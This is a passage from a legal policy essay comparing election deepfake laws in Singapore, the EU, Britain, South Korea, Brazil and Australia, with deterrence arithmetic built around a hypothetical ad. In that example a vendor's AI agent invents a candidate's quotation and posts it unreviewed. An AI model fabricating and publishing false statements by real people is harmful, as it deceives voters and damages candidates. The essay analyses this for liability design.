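The bill's examples show that it covers even small falsehoods. It applies to a video that adds a long pause between two sentences a candidate really spoke, and to one that changes the site of a real public housing promise from a vacant plot to the grounds of a temple. Such a pause can make a politician look confused, but an American court would probably see it as trivial, and defamation law would not easily cover it.

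Under Singapore's law, publishers are liable only if they knew, or should reasonably have known, that the content was election advertising. They also have a defence if they prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they did not know the depiction was false and had no reason to believe it was. This is a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the defendant. A prosecutor under Minnesota's law must prove at least reckless disregard, whereas in Singapore the volunteer who shares a fake would have to prove that she had no reason to suspect it. Singapore's law would not apply if she sent it only to friends in a private chat, and it exempts authorised news agencies when they publish election news.

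The maximum sentence is a fine of S$1,000 (about $780) or 12 months in prison, or both. The returning officer, the official in charge of the election, has a more practical power to order people and platforms to remove or block a fake. A social media company that ignores an order without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Candidates can request an order, but knowingly making a false declaration in the request is an offence. Most American deepfake laws lack this safeguard, which is useful because a candidate caught on a genuine recording has a strong incentive to call it fake.

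The general election of May 2025 was the first under the new law, but it provides little evidence about the deepfake offence. The best-known orders required Meta to block posts by foreigners, under a neighbouring section of the same act. Parliament had used the deepfake bill to extend the returning officer's power to that section, so the bill also helped officials remove real opinions.

### The European Union's marks and labels

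The EU has no ban on election deepfakes, but Article 50 of its AI Act requires disclosure. Providers, the companies that supply AI generators, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-detectable form, as far as technically feasible. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The act defines a deepfake by its appearance, as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic.

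Intent is irrelevant to whether someone has broken either rule, though regulators can consider it when they set the fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For evidently satirical or artistic work, the disclosure only has to acknowledge the synthetic content in a way that does not spoil the work, which answers the objection that a label would ruin satire. A volunteer who makes a fake at home for her own amusement is not a deployer.

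Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that year's amendment to the act gave providers with generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The rules are too new to have an enforcement record. They also depend on each other, since a machine-readable mark helps a voter only if the platform reads it and displays a notice. Even with a notice, a fake would keep some of its influence, as fakes did in the experiments on warnings.

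A separate EU regulation on political advertising, fully in force since 10 October 2025, requires paid political ads to identify their sponsor and the election they concern. It also bans sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. It does not require the ads to be true. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed many ads that broke no rule. A campaign that wants to spread a fake in the EU now has to use ordinary posts or other outlets.

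The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires no proof of fault. But a candidate could not use it against a voice-cloning service over a damaged reputation or a lost election, because it compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault against AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025. A candidate would therefore have to rely on national law. In Germany, for example, a court has treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements.

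### Section 106 and the Woolas case

British law reverses the burden of proof in much the same way as Singapore's, and did so long before AI. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 bans false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct that are meant to affect the election result. To avoid liability, speakers must show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. Sincere belief alone is therefore not a defence, whereas the American actual malice rule protects an honest but careless critic.

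The section also provides a quick remedy. A court can temporarily forbid someone to repeat the statement if there is prima facie proof that it is false, meaning enough evidence to decide the point unless someone rebuts it. By contrast, Michigan rules out preliminary injunctions against deepfakes.

Phil Woolas, a Labour minister, held his seat in north-west England by 103 votes in May 2010. His leaflets claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, had courted extremists who advocated violence, had refused to condemn threats against Woolas, and had broken a promise to live in the constituency. Watkins petitioned a special election court. In November its two judges, applying the criminal standard of proof, found Woolas guilty, declared the election void and barred him from the House of Commons for three years.

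On review, the High Court upheld the findings about extremism but quashed the one about the broken promise, because that claim concerned his political conduct rather than his personal character. The distinction protects arguments about policy even when they are false.

The Woolas case shows that a European democracy can unseat a member of parliament for lying without obvious damage to political debate, and without proof that the lie produced his 103-vote majority. It is weaker evidence for putting the burden of proof on the candidate. The judges found that Woolas did not believe the claims about extremism, so he would probably have lost under an American test of knowledge too. A candidate who trusted an AI summary and published its invented scandal would be a better test of the "reasonable grounds" requirement. The remedy took six months, and it worked because Woolas had put his name to the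 leaflets. If an anonymous account had posted them, Watkins would have had nobody to accuse, unless he could trace the account to Woolas or one of the agents British candidates are responsible for.

### Speed, mistakes and makers who are never found

| Rule | Test for the content | Mental element that remains | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Hard to tell from reality, within 90 days of the vote | Campaigning purpose, and awareness of the facts for a conviction | Deletion; up to seven years in prison |
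| Brazil | Realistic fake in electoral advertising | Aim of helping or harming a candidacy; knowledge for the crime | Deletion; fines; loss of candidacy or office |
| Singapore | Realistic fake of a candidate, in the election period | Negligence, with the burden on the accused | Deletion or blocking; up to 12 months in prison |
| European Union | Deepfake without disclosure | None | Fines |
| Britain | False claim about personal character | Aim of affecting the result; belief on reasonable grounds is a defence | Court order; loss of the seat |

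The best argument for content-based rules is that officials can act without finding the maker. An American prosecutor cannot begin to prove what an anonymous account holder knew, but a Korean official only needs to check what the clip shows and whether it appeared during the restricted period before an election.

The benefit of the deletions is harder to judge, because a count of requests does not show how many people had already watched each clip. If Korean deepfakes resemble those that Livernoche and colleagues found in the 2025 Canadian election, where harmful ones drew a tiny share of views, most of the 10,510 would have reached few voters anyway. The benefit would then come from removing the few that were about to spread, and would depend on how quickly they were removed, not on the total number removed.

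The totals also don't measure how many requests were wrong. If 5% of the Korean requests in 2025 were, they would have targeted more than 500 lawful posts, most of them by people with little reason to spend money on contesting a deletion. Platforms also have more incentive to remove posts than to keep them up. In Singapore, a company risks S$1 million by ignoring an order and nothing comparable by obeying a bad one, and Brazilian platforms share liability for what they leave up. Brazil lets some users ask a court to restore a post that a platform removed without an order, but they have to show that it was lawful. If a campaign lasts three weeks and a satirist wins in the fourth, the post is restored after the campaign has ended.

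Korea's ban avoids one source of error because officials don't have to judge whether a clip is true or harmful. But it does so by forbidding much harmless speech, including a candidate's labelled cartoonish double if it is realistic enough. For that reason I think Brazil's 72-hour window is easier to defend than Korea's 90-day one. A rebuttal can usually reach voters within three months, but may not in the last three days.

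Selective enforcement is a more serious worry where the rule is vague or the enforcer answers to one side. Of the four judges who allowed the video of Jair Bolsonaro, two were his appointees to Brazil's Supreme Court. That looks bad, but a third, Dias Toffoli, was Lula's appointee, and Nunes Marques, one of Bolsonaro's, later suspended posts attacking Lula. Although the record does not show bias, a definition settled by one vote weeks before an election will leave the losing side suspicious whatever the judges' reasons. In Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, the returning officer is a civil servant who decides within days what voters may see. Opposition candidates have to trust him to act as quickly against a minister's fake as against theirs.

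Deterrence looks weak so far. Korean deepfakes multiplied after the country adopted a maximum sentence of seven years, though it is unknown how many there would have been without it. A maker whose post is removed, and who faces no further action, can easily upload another. In 2026 Brazil tried to address this by requiring platforms to remove copies of a banned item without a new order, which makes reposting slightly harder but does not identify the maker.

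Officials still consider intent when they decide whom to pursue. In 2026, the Korean authorities reserved warnings and complaints for cases they considered intentional or malicious. The statute makes no such distinction for the ban itself, so the commission's staff chose about 35 cases out of thousands by their own standard, which no court had tested.

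## Mixed rules compared on one advertisement

South Korean election officials ask platforms to delete realistic fakes whatever the maker intended, but reserve warnings and criminal complaints for cases they consider deliberate. In practice they follow a mixed rule, although the statute does not contain one. Legislators could write one into law. The ad from the invented mayoral race is a good test of a mixed rule because the people behind it were careless but perhaps not dishonest.

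In that race, a vendor's AI agent posted an unlabelled video that falsely shows the opponent saying she will close two fire stations. The campaign manager had asked for forty ads and told the vendor to post whichever tested best, and nobody had watched this one.

### Who is liable under each rule

Under the mixed rule in the last row of the table, anyone who publishes a fake that looks real must withdraw and correct it once officials tell them to, whatever they intended. Those who refuse pay a modest fine. Those who knew the scene was false, or meant to deceive voters, pay a much larger one.

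| Rule | Campaign | Vendor | Tool provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose to deceive | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable only if the manager noticed the risk | Liable if staff had seen the agent invent quotations | Not liable | Not liable |
| Negligence in checking | Liable | Liable | Liable if it left out a reasonable safeguard | Probably not liable |
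| Strict liability for an unlabelled fake | Liable | Liable | Liable only if the statute covers makers | Not liable |
| Mixed rule | Must withdraw and correct | Must withdraw and correct; larger fine if staff knew | No duty unless the statute covers makers | No duty |

Under a rule that requires a purpose to deceive, nobody is liable. The manager wanted votes, the vendor wanted to keep its client, and neither meant to deceive anyone. Under a recklessness rule, the vendor is liable if its staff had seen the agent invent quotations on earlier jobs and still let it post ads unread. In that case, a court might also hold the campaign liable in a civil suit because the vendor spoke in the campaign's name.

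Negligence easily covers the campaign and the vendor, since either could have watched the ad, but it is harder to apply to the developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a debated test under which people are negligent if the probability of a harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the burden of preventing it. This developer's burden would be heavy, because it would have to train its model to distrust ordinary scripts about fire stations. Developers can also argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model (tricks it past its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. The article would allow that defence only for sophisticated tricks, and nobody tricked the model here.

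Under the mixed rule, the campaign's position changes on the day officials pass on the opponent's complaint, because until then nobody at the campaign knew about the false quotation. If the campaign leaves the ad up for another week, it does so knowingly.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose that checking one ad against the opponent's record costs $50, and that 5% of unchecked ads contain a false scene. Somebody notices half of those scenes, and the fine is $10,000. These numbers are invented, so they can show how the parts of a rule interact but not how strong any real deterrent is.

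An unchecked ad has a 2.5% chance of containing a false scene that somebody notices. If officials can prove intent in 10% of those cases, the chance of a fine is 0.25% and the expected fine, meaning the average over many ads, is $25. A campaign that cares only about money will not spend $50 on a check to avoid that. If an effect-based case succeeds 80% of the time, the expected fine is $200, so a check saves money on average. For all forty ads, the campaign would spend $2,000 on checks to avoid $8,000 in expected fines.

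Legislators could keep the intent-based rule and raise the fine. On these figures, checking would save a campaign money once the fine passed $20,000. But the 10% is an average over honest and dishonest campaigns. A campaign that suspected nothing has no intent to prove, so if courts are accurate its expected fine is zero, and raising the fine gives it no reason to check. Checking could even expose it to liability, because a staff member who notices something odd and runs the ad anyway would then be reckless.

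The effect-based result is also fragile. If people notice only one false scene in ten, the expected fine falls to $40 and nobody checks, and people tend to miss dull fakes like one about fire stations. A campaign would also do better not to check if it values the votes won by each false scene at more than $3,000, because removing those scenes would cost it over $150 per ad on average, on top of the $50 for checking.

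If a label is a complete defence, software can label all forty ads for almost nothing, and the manager still has no reason to watch them. Voters would then see a labelled fake of the opponent, which would keep some of its influence, as the experiments on warnings found. A legislature that wants campaigns to check quotations therefore cannot treat a label as a complete defence.

### What the same fine does to a lawful joke

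Suppose a comedian's satirical video is legal and worth $100 to her. She will publish it if the risk that a tribunal wrongly fines her $10,000 is at most 1%. At a 0.5% risk, her expected fine is $50 and she publishes. At a 3% risk, her expected fine is $300 and she withholds the video.

The risk is probably lower under an intent-based rule, because the joke is evidence that she did not mean to deceive. Under an appearance test, the tribunal has to guess what a reasonable viewer would believe. Her audience also loses something when she stays silent, and officials never see the videos that people decided not to post.

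She may stay silent even if she expects to win. A 2% chance of paying a lawyer $6,000 costs her $120 on average, more than the video is worth. In a passage from *Counterman* that Ayres and Balkin quote, Justice Kagan similarly noted that speakers may worry about the expense of a legal fight.

The table combines the two calculations. It assumes a 0.5% risk of a wrongful penalty under the intent-based rule and 3% under the others.

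| Rule | Expected cost of an unchecked ad | Does a $50 check pay? | Expected cost of the satire | Does she publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based, $10,000 fine | $25 | No | $50 | Yes |
| Effect-based, $10,000 fine | $200 | Yes | $300 | No |
| Effect-based, $3,000 fine | $60 | Yes | $90 | Yes |
| Correction only, costing $1,000 | $20 | No | $30 | Yes |

The smaller fine does best because $10,000 was four times what the effect-based rule needed to make checking worthwhile. On these figures, any fine between $2,500 and about $3,300 does that without silencing the comedian. If the risk of a wrongful fine rises above 4%, no fine does both. Real legislators know none of these rates, so they cannot confidently aim for such a narrow range. They could fine only paid campaign ads, which would leave most comedians alone, but a campaign could then pass its fakes to unpaid supporters.

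### Penalties that rise with fault

The most familiar mixed rule imposes a small sanction for a fake that somebody should have caught and a large one for a lie. American copyright law works this way. As Ayres and Balkin note, a person can infringe a copyright without intending to, but wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work. The ordinary maximum is $30,000. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar scale in defamation, where the required fault ranges from negligence to recklessness depending on the statement's subject and target.

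Gervais and Nay would add a criminal tier for people who deploy AI systems recklessly. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knowingly exposed others to a substantial and unjustifiable danger, but not that anyone intended a particular harm. A vendor that had seen its agent invent quotations could be guilty even if the next forty ads were accurate.

The mixed design improves the incentives. Suppose the campaign pays $3,000 for any realistic fake and another $50,000 if officials prove intent, which they do in 10% of noticed cases. The extra penalty adds $125 to the expected cost of each unchecked ad for a dishonest campaign, but almost nothing for an honest campaign or the comedian.

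However, officials who can collect $3,000 without proving intent may seldom try to prove it. The Korean figures of two criminal complaints and thousands of deletion requests are consistent with that, though officials often could not identify the maker. A deliberate forger might then pay the same as a careless volunteer, which scaling was meant to prevent. In the United States, a candidate suing for defamation must also prove actual malice before she can recover anything, so the lower tier would have to be a label duty or a regulatory fine. A label duty is also legally risky, since judges have ruled against California's compulsory label for parody and, provisionally, against Montana's label rule. Courts have not yet ruled on a duty to label every realistic fake in a paid ad.

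### Presumptions that the speaker must rebut

Legislators can also presume fault and let the accused disprove it. Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, but they do not say whether the program's user could rebut the presumption. Two Australian states have enacted more precise rules.

South Australia's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* bans election ads in which an AI-generated version of a real person does something they never did. Prosecutors need not prove intent. Defendants avoid liability by proving that everyone depicted gave written consent, or that they took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the law. The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$10,000 for a company. The ban was in force before the state's March 2026 election, according to the South Australian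 Attorney-General's Department's *Robocalls, AI ads banned under electoral reforms* (2025).

Giving a speech is presumably an act, so the fire station ad would be illegal there. The manager could say that he took no part in the content, although he chose the subject. But he would also have to show that he could not reasonably have known about the fake, and he could have found out just by watching the ad. The vendor's defence would fail for the same reason. A platform would probably have a good defence until the opponent complained, and a poor one afterwards.

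New South Wales adopted the same defence in March 2026, for offences that carry up to six months in prison. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026) reports that members of parliament disagreed over whether the offences were consistent with the Australian Constitution's implied freedom of political communication.

Both bans cover much satire because neither depends on whether viewers would think the scene was real. New South Wales exempts cartoons and animated drawings, but a lifelike fake of a senator working a supermarket till would still need her consent. This matters because most political deepfakes are not meant to deceive. Roth and Gotsis cite work by C. Walker and colleagues, who sorted about 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential race and found that 78.3% relied on things like humour and emotion rather than deception.

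An innocent person may be unable to rebut a presumption about their state of mind. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the Knight Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* that officials find it hard to judge whether a speaker is sincere, especially when they despise the speaker's views. The volunteer who shared a clip she thought was real would have to persuade such an official that her mistake was reasonable. An American prosecutor could not use a presumption to avoid proving an element of a crime, so this design fits civil penalties better.

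### Duties for each company in the chain

A third group of proposals gives each company a duty based on what it controls. In *Combatting deepfakes*, written for the campaign group Control AI, Miotti and Wasil (2024) propose making developers liable for negligence if they do not build in reasonable safeguards. Companies that offer models or rent out computing power would have to verify their customers, watch for misuse and cut off offenders, much as banks must look out for money laundering. As a precedent for requiring safeguards, Miotti and Wasil cite satellite navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds to prevent their use in missiles.

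Miotti and Wasil also explain why intent is a poor test for toolmakers. A British bill from 2023 covered people who made equipment intending it to produce intimate images without consent. The two point out that a company could sell software designed for that purpose and claim it expected customers to obtain consent. The company could not use that defence if the law instead required it to take precautions.

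Verifying customers would not have stopped the fire station ad, because the vendor was a legitimate business with an ordinary request. A machine-readable mark might have helped if the platform had read it and shown a notice. The most useful rule would have required the tool provider to demand a recording or document for every quotation, which would have blocked this ad without anyone having to judge the vendor's motives. That rule would also block invented dialogue in an obvious sketch unless users could mark it as fiction, and a liar could mark a false quotation as fiction too.

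Companies can carry out these duties only if they run the model on their own computers. Miotti and Wasil contrast OpenAI's image generator, which customers use through an account that the company can suspend, with DeepFaceLab, which people download and run themselves. DeepFaceLab's developers cannot see what users make or take the software back. A determined forger will choose the downloaded tool, so identity checks would mostly burden honest customers. The duties could still do some good when a careless campaign uses whatever service is convenient.

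### Correction on notice

Under a notice rule, people who publish a fake in good faith are not liable until someone tells them about it, and then they must act. *Law Proofing the Future* finds much the same idea in existing defamation law, where a company's liability for false AI text depends on its design errors or on what it knowingly continued to publish. In May 2024 the Election Commission of India told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

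South Australia combines notice with its ban. The electoral commissioner can ask the distributor of an illegal AI ad to withdraw it and publish a correction, and a court that later sets the penalty must consider the distributor's response. This is the closest enacted version of the mixed rule in the table, except that intent does not raise the maximum penalty. If the distributor refuses, the state's Supreme Court can order a withdrawal only if the commissioner proves the case beyond reasonable doubt, which is a demanding standard for an urgent remedy.

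Enforcement of the state's older rule on misleading ads can fail or come too late. In one dispute, the commissioner found that a senator and a rival politician had both made misleading claims and asked them to publish retractions. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* reported that the senator did so and his rival declined. During a 2024 by-election, the commission resorted to tagging the state Liberal Party in a public post on X to get its attention. Shteyman's *Libs withdraw election ad after 'unusual' intervention* reported that the party withdrew the ad minutes before the polls closed, after nearly everyone had voted.

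A campaign that only has to correct its fakes still benefits from each one until the correction, and in the table above, the $1,000 cost of a correction gave it no reason to check its ads. The fire station ad ran three weeks before the vote, which left time for a correction, but the opponent had to notice the ad first, and the agent could post another invented quotation the next day. A duty to correct should therefore supplement a fine for the first publication rather than replace it.

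### Bans limited to false voting information

Another way to reduce the risk to honest speakers is to punish only checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, as Judge Mendez suggested. Volokh explains the appeal of this limit in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Could Lies About "Election Procedures" Generally Be Punished?*. Much of the worry about punishing election lies comes from the range of statements a law could cover and from disputes over what counts as fact or opinion, and a polling date raises neither problem. According to a legal brief he signed, officials also have less room for arbitrary enforcement when a statement is easy to verify.

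This design has good but uncertain prospects in court. The Supreme Court's passing remark in support of such laws came in a case about polling places, and Volokh doubts that the justices clearly meant it to apply to public debate generally. He also notes that lower courts have generally allowed punishment for lies about who wrote or endorsed campaign material. A legislature would therefore have some legal support for also covering forged endorsements, like those alleged in the New York charges against Jonathan Rinaldi.

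Such a law would not reach the fire station ad, and it might be hard to apply even to the Biden call, whose script implied a false rule about voting without quite stating one. Officials must again interpret what a message meant if the law covers misleading implications, but a careful consultant can word a message to avoid a law that covers only false statements.

### Generation logs as evidence

Any rule that considers intent requires evidence of what people knew, and AI tools can record much of that evidence. A generation log might contain the instructions, like the alleged face-swap prompts in the Rinaldi case, as well as drafts, test scores and the names of staff who opened each file.

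For the fire station ad, the log would show that the manager asked only for ads about the opponent's record and that nobody opened the video before it ran. This would clear him of acting purposely but prove that he did not check the ad. The vendor's older logs could settle whether its agent had invented quotations before, and access records could show whether any employee had read those logs.

Gervais and Nay want regulators to require logging, reviews after an incident and version control, which records exactly which software was running. The version matters because an agent that never invented a quotation in March may start inventing them after an update in April. They would also let courts draw inferences from missing records. Otherwise, a vendor that kept honest records would be easier to convict than one that deleted them.

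If logs let officials prove intent in 40% of cases instead of 10%, the expected fine under the $10,000 intent-based rule would rise from $25 to $100, and checking would save the campaign money. This would work only on campaigns whose logs would show intent, and the log of a manager who never thought about false quotations would not.

Identity checks and access to logs would considerably reduce privacy. A campaign's logs contain its strategy, opposition research, rejected drafts of attacks, and possibly personal data about voters. An official from the rival party could use a weak complaint to read all of it three weeks before the vote. Ordinary users would have to worry that a prosecutor could present an unposted joke or angry draft as evidence of a plan. Identity checks would also end anonymity for people who use these tools to criticise officials. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an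 Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because critics may have good reason to fear retaliation.

Legislators could limit the damage by leaving logs with the vendor or tool provider, letting a judge release only the entries behind the disputed clip, and requiring deletion after the deadline for complaints. The provider could give officials a digital fingerprint of each log on the day the ad ran, so that they could detect later tampering without seeing the contents. These limits would protect most users, but they would hide the vendor's earlier jobs, which would hold the best evidence of recklessness. A judge would need some reason to suspect the vendor before opening those records, and the opponent may have none, since she knows only that she never made the speech.
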